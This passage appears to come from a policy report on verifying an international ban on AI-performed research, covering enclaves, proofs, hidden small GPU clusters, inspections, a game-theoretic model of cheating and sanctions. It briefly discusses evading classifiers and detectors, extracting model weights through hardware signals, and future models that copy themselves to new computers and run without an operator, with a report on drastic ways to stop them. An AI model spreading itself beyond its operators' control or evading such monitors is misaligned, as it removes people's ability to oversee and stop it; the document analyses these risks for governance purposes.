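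This works only if a rival government trusts the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that an enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer puts into each chip, and on all the software inside it behaving properly. The best-known enclaves come from American companies such as Intel and AMD, so China would have to believe that no American agency has the secret numbers or a backdoor. The software must also be open to inspection, but that helps anyone who wants to evade the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's detector of training was weakest against evaders who knew how it worked, and a text classifier would probably have the same problem.

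A zero-knowledge proof would avoid most of this. It is a mathematical certificate that a computation gave a stated result, and it reveals nothing else about the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that such proofs now exist for language models but take too much computation to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove each token from a model with seven billion weights. Proving only the verdict of a small classifier would take far less computation. Even so, if each proof took one second, producing 100 million a day would require almost 1,160 machines running around the clock.

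Outside sensors could also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the design and weights of models, and even to reconstruct users' text. A sensor precise enough to recognise hidden training might therefore be useful for spying. The slower readings that Rahman and Tajdari use presumably reveal much less, but the operator can falsify them more easily.

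Researchers differ on how close a solution is. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI through six mostly independent layers of evidence, three technical and three based on people. They expect the technical layers to be open to evasion until much more research is done, and they consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor or control inference. Fifteen already had a commercial basis, but none was rated adequate against a capable state running its own models. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgements, though a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

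In late 2026, a government could use auditors, records, random checks and some physical measurements to make a large programme at a declared site difficult to hide. These would not give it full proof of compliance, and a small project would still have a good chance of going unnoticed. Both governments would therefore have to accept that risk or forbid research-capable models at most sites.

### Preventing misuse for surveillance

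A system that reads every request to find AI researchers could also find journalists, opposition politicians or a company's competitors. The operator would only have to change what the classifier detects, and users would not notice. Scher warns of political repression, suppression of legitimate research, excessive surveillance and leaks. Ansari writes that monitoring each request affects privacy far more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

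Some verification methods would increase the danger by creating an archive. The design by Cankaya and colleagues requires the company to keep the originals of all the data it has hashed for as long as the agreement demands. These could include years of private conversations, which a government could seize or a thief could copy. A shorter period would reduce the damage but give inspectors less time to find a violation. Since a research project produces many records, the authority could probably take a few days to select records at random for checking, and let the company delete the rest soon after.

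Several safeguards would limit what the system can reveal. Scher wants automated checks first, with people looking only when necessary. *Agentic Witnessing* would limit inspectors to yes-or-no answers, because an inspector who learns only that a project passed cannot copy its contents. Baker and colleagues would restrict technical verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Their size limit would protect most small organisations, but it would exempt many of the clusters that could do efficiency research. A drafter could require monitoring of the content of requests only where research-capable models run.

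The authority could also make it harder to change the classifier in secret by writing the permitted search categories into the treaty, publishing a hash of each approved version, and requiring more than one government to agree to an update. Every enclave would have to show that it ran an approved version. These steps would not help if the categories were too broad from the start, so outside experts would need to test the classifier on lawful research and political speech before anyone used it.

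Users have little protection if they never learn that someone has read their conversations. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that must record a signed declaration of what it discloses, which users can see. In a test, the information that reached an outside recipient matched the declarations, and the service declared an investigation report before delivering it. Immediate notice could warn a violator, so an authority might want to delay it during an investigation. A court could limit the delay to a fixed period, after which the user would see the declaration whether or not the inspectors had found anything.

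## Undeclared computers, copied models and the time to respond

A rule against AI-performed research is hardest to enforce on computers that inspectors do not know about. A few chips are enough to run a copy of a research-capable model and to test small improvements to training methods. The tools for monitoring declared sites cannot be used on these chips until somebody finds them.

### Why a research-capable model is hard to take back

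Barnett thinks preventing a research-capable model is much easier than controlling every small cluster that could run it. He rates both the creation and the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments could still undo a failure of chip monitoring or a loss of political support for inspections.

Nobody can prove they have deleted every copy of a model's weights. Ordinary training puts the weights on many chips at once and saves numerous snapshots along the way. Even if a tamper-proof log recorded all of these, someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and the developer would find this easier than any outsider. Barnett therefore wants governments to monitor the developer's inference and watch for smuggled weights as soon as such a model exists. He warns that someone may already have taken a copy by then.

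Scher points out that research-capable models also remove a second obstacle to a secret project, which used to need scarce human experts as well as chips. Once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only chips. Before that, a government that recruited top researchers risked being noticed. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. If ten of them stopped publishing and moved to the same city, a foreign intelligence agency might well find out.

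The models of late 2026 probably still need a supervisor or two, but so few people are easy to hide.

Barnett also considers future models that could copy themselves to new computers and keep running without an operator. He cites a RAND report on how governments might stop such a model once it had spread widely. The options in the report include shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, but even these might fail.

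### How much research could 16 chips supply?

Under the MIRI draft, nobody has to declare a cluster of 16 H100s or fewer. Someone could therefore buy and run one legally, and would break the law only by using it for restricted research.

DeepSeek's published figures for one day of its service in early 2025 give a rough idea of what such a cluster can do. The company used about 227 servers on average, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. Together, the servers processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. At that rate, two servers, or 16 chips, would generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek's users each received 20 to 22 tokens per second. At 20 tokens per second per agent, the two servers could generate text for about 860 agents at once.

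A small research cluster would probably do much worse, for several reasons:

- DeepSeek spreads each copy of its model over far more than 16 chips, which makes every chip more productive.
- Its users' requests are mostly short. A research agent has to keep a lot of code and many results in view, which takes up memory and slows the writing.
- Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, so little space is left for the agents' work.

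Other factors push the estimate up. Newer software gets more output from the same chips, a smaller model may be good enough, and agents don't need to write anything while they wait for an experiment to finish. The table below shows DeepSeek's rate and two lower ones. Its last column uses the 800 hours of agent work in Anthropic's study of weak supervision.

| Assumed speed | Tokens written a day | Agents writing at once | Time to supply 800 agent-hours |
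|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's rate | 1.5 billion | 860 | About 1 hour |
| One tenth of it | 150 million | 86 | About 9 hours |
| One hundredth of it | 15 million | 9 | About 4 days |

The middle row seems the most reasonable for planning, although the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Running around the clock, 86 agents work as many hours as about 260 people on eight-hour days, but they would not match 260 good researchers because copies of one model share the same blind spots.

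The cluster also has to run the agents' experiments. If it split its time evenly between running the agents and running their experiments, it could perform about 10^22 FLOP of training every two weeks. That is enough for only ten experiments of 10^21 FLOP, shared among dozens of agents, so compute for experiments would probably limit a single small cluster's research long before the number of agents did. The cluster could still make real progress on methods whose benefits are measurable in small runs.

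An operator could get around this by running agents on one cluster and experiments on several others. Under the draft, computers that work together count as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal. But the sites would only have to exchange code and short reports, which look like ordinary internet traffic.

Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall, for example to eight chips. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for the largest open models unless the operator compresses them. That limit would be a useful obstacle, but people could still run smaller models.

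### Which models could a hidden operator obtain?

An operator who cannot steal a closed model has to use an open-weight one. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap still held in November, the best open models would be roughly as good as July's closed models, which could already do the engineering for a research project.

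Open models may lag further behind closed ones in research ability. General benchmarks can overstate the ability of open models, especially if their developers tuned them to the tests or trained them on the output of closed models. The comparison also leaves out the strongest closed models, which companies have not released. But even with a lag of a year, a hidden operator would have something like Claude Opus 4.5, which could already program well.

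A halt to training would stop new open models from catching up with closed ones, so the weights already public on the day it begins would matter most. Long negotiations would be risky because developers could publish stronger models while governments talked. Once the halt began, the gap could still narrow if someone stole a closed model or secretly trained an open one further.

### How small can a site be before nobody can find it?

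Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, study how enforcement weakens as a violation requires fewer chips. They define the enforcement breaking point as the size at which a policy stops working. The search for hidden chips fails first. They expect monitoring of declared chips and tracking of new ones to keep working at small sizes, but to cost more.

The table gives sizes in H100 equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the three larger sites. The last row and the training times follow from Koopmanschap and Barten's power figures and the MIRI draft's speed per chip.

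| Chips | Power | What an observer might see | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 4 months | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 3 years | 4 months |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 32 years | 3 years |
| 16 | 16 kW | Two servers in a room | 200 years | 20 years |

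Detection mostly works down to about 10,000 chips and becomes much harder below that. The evidence for this boundary is thin and comes largely from one program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better with unpublished methods. But sites may also be harder to detect if a violator hides them, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

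Sales records help, but they have gaps. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would fill more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips each.

AI-performed research makes this worse in two ways. First, the smallest site that matters is now one that can run a useful AI researcher, rather than one that can train a dangerous model, and 16 chips are already far below the breaking point. Second, the research shrinks the site needed for training. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train. Training it in four months would take 10,000 chips, which a satellite would probably spot. If hidden AI agents make training ten times as efficient, 1,000 chips are enough, and the site looks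 like any mid-sized commercial building. At today's pace of research, which improves efficiency sixfold a year, that tenfold gain takes about 15 months. At double the pace, it takes under eight months.

A hidden cluster also becomes somewhat harder to keep running over time. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips usually last only a few years. If the authority tracks every new chip from the factory, the cluster's owner will struggle to replace chips as they wear out. Large hidden projects would suffer most, because a small operator needs so few chips that theft or smuggling could supply enough.

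### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the best way to find covert projects. He suggests modelling rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would also protect informants and their families from retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that stops them from reporting, and offer them asylum.

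The main weakness of rewards is that a project run by AI agents has few people who could report it. The only person on site may be a supervisor who is loyal to the project. A share of the penalties is also a poor incentive when the violator is a government that refuses to pay them, so the authority would need its own fund. It could also reward people outside the project, such as chip dealers, electricians and landlords, who may notice a suspicious cluster without knowing what it does.

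Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, follow payments for chips and recruit informants. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which an agent pretends to want chips for a secret project and waits to see who offers them. When AI systems do the research, agencies lose some of their clues, because the project hires fewer people and fewer colleagues exchange messages. Agencies can still look for chip purchases, but buying 16 H100s is weak evidence of a secret project because plenty of legitimate businesses buy that many.

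Interviews with researchers can also miss the person who runs a hidden cluster, who may never have worked at an AI company and may not be on anyone's list. Scher suggests polygraph tests for people who are listed, but scientists have not shown that these tests are reliable, so the authority should use a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

### Inspections

The draft lets governments request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must approve each inspection unanimously. The host must then let inspectors in within 24 hours, and until they enter, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

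These rules suit a large data centre, which nobody can empty in a day. They are much less useful against two servers, whose owner could encrypt or destroy the evidence before inspectors arrived. The limit of 20 is also tiny compared with the number of possible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use at least 100 kilowatts, and a 16-chip cluster uses far less power. Inspectors therefore need good information before they ask to visit.

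The unanimity requirement also lets the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" that the host cannot refuse, though no member has ever done so. Scher suggests letting an international judge approve search warrants, with the host country agreeing to the judge's appointment in advance. This would make it harder for the host to block a search, but major powers would be less likely to accept the system.

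Domestic police could search small sites more easily than foreign inspectors could, because police already have legal powers to enter buildings and demand records. Many governments would also have their own reasons to stop a private group. But police would be no help if their own government ran the project.

### Keeping research-capable models from spreading

Better security for weights would force most hidden operators to use open models. Scher doubts that companies could keep out a well-resourced state, and the output checks that Rinberg and colleagues tested cover only one way of smuggling weights out. Security is therefore more useful against small groups and criminals than against rival governments. It also has to protect training methods, which Scher says are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. An employee could remember an important method without copying a file.

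Governments could also forbid developers from publishing the weights of research-capable models. Scher considers the closest precedent to be a 2013 decision by the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to add a category of hacking software to their list of restricted goods. The main weakness of a ban is that people would keep the models they have already downloaded, and a single country that refuses to join could publish new ones. A ban still seems worth having, because each new open model gives hidden operators a better starting point.

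Limits on building such models would be the most effective of these measures if they came in time. Scher gives the example of a 5% ceiling on code in training data. To check compliance, inspectors would have to establish which data the developer used, which they cannot yet do reliably, and then have a program separate the code from other text.

The ceiling may also be too high. A 5% limit would still allow 750 billion tokens of code in a training set of 15 trillion tokens. Nobody knows how much code a model needs before it can do useful research, and a model might learn some of the necessary skill from mathematics or textbooks. The ceiling would not affect existing models.

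### Why an agreement may become harder to keep

Finding a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development for 36 months, with the follower starting six months behind the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. The leader has those 12 months to discover the violation and respond.

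The pause freezes both countries' AI systems, but their stocks of chips keep growing, and the model assumes that computation doubles every six months. A country that cheats later can therefore do more research each month. After one year of the pause, the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months, and after two years it falls to 5.7 months, even though neither country has visibly gained on the other.

Gan then asks whether both countries would willingly pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. The outcomes have these values for each country:

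- 2.5 if both keep the agreement
- 3.2 for a country that cheats and gets away with it
- 1.0 if both race, which is also what happens when the victim discovers the cheating in time and restarts its own programme
- 0.6 for a country that keeps waiting while the other advances

Let p be the chance of discovering a violation in time. A country has no incentive to cheat if its expected payoff from cheating, 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p, is at most the 2.5 it gets from cooperating, so p must be at least 32%. As the time available gets shorter, keeping p at that level requires faster discovery, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing and will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, the required spending exceeds this gain once the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

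| Change to the model | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | None |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computation doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Safety research helps by making cooperation less risky and therefore more valuable. With cheaper monitoring, cooperation would last almost to the end of the pause. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, so the model no longer applies.

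Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost as illustrations, so these dates are not forecasts, and other reasonable choices change the result a great deal. When Gan replaces the assumed risks of catastrophe with those from the same paper's simulation of AI development, in which an open race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive, although in the main example the leader would still reach the most advanced systems first after restarting on schedule.

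A deterrence level of 32% may also be too low for governments that fear catastrophe. In the model, that level removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

### How hidden research would shorten the response time

Gan assumes that countries that keep the agreement stop all research on more capable AI. A small hidden cluster could make this assumption false long before its owner began a large training run. If a better method is worth as much as extra computation, doubling the efficiency of the follower's research has the same effect as six months of growth in its chips. A tenfold improvement is worth about 20 months, which in the main example would make the agreement unworkable from the first day.

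Hidden research would also raise the cost of monitoring. The model assumes a country can buy monitoring at a fixed price, but a few servers are much harder to find than a large data centre. In Gan's example, doubling the cost is enough to prevent the countries from ever cooperating. The growth of computation is easier to control. The MIRI draft lets its council limit the yearly production of AI chips, which would slow the clock in Gan's model and leave less spare capacity for a breakout.

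### Sanctions

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have to punish its own researchers and organisations for restricted research, with penalties that match the severity of the violation and are strong enough to deter. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison sentences in American law on nuclear secrets as a precedent. The coalition would first use diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa refusals against a state that broke the rules. If these failed, its members could take stronger action to disrupt the state's project. Barnett thinks that might mean military force in an extreme case.

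The coalition could also disable the declared chips of a country that keeps breaking the rules, which Scher and colleagues expect might be necessary. The draft requires owners to switch off chips whenever inspectors cannot be sure how they are being used. The threat of losing declared chips is probably the best one against a state with a large AI industry, because the state could lose far more in lawful AI services than it would gain from a small hidden project. It would have little effect on a private group that owns only the hidden cluster.

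Two servers in a rented room could belong to a rogue engineer or to an intelligence agency, and the evidence might look the same. A fair rule would punish a state that obstructs the investigation, but not one that finds the cluster itself, reports it promptly and prosecutes the owner. A violation by the United States or China would be harder to handle, because the draft's council can take new action only if both agree. The other country would then have to act alone, most likely by restarting its own development.

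Sanctions can't make people forget a better training method, so if hidden agents have already found one, the authority has to assume that copies exist, lower the compute cap and look for the method in declared training runs. It should also agree in advance on the response to each kind of violation, because economic sanctions can take months to negotiate. In Gan's main example, delaying the response by one month shortens the period of cooperation by about four months.
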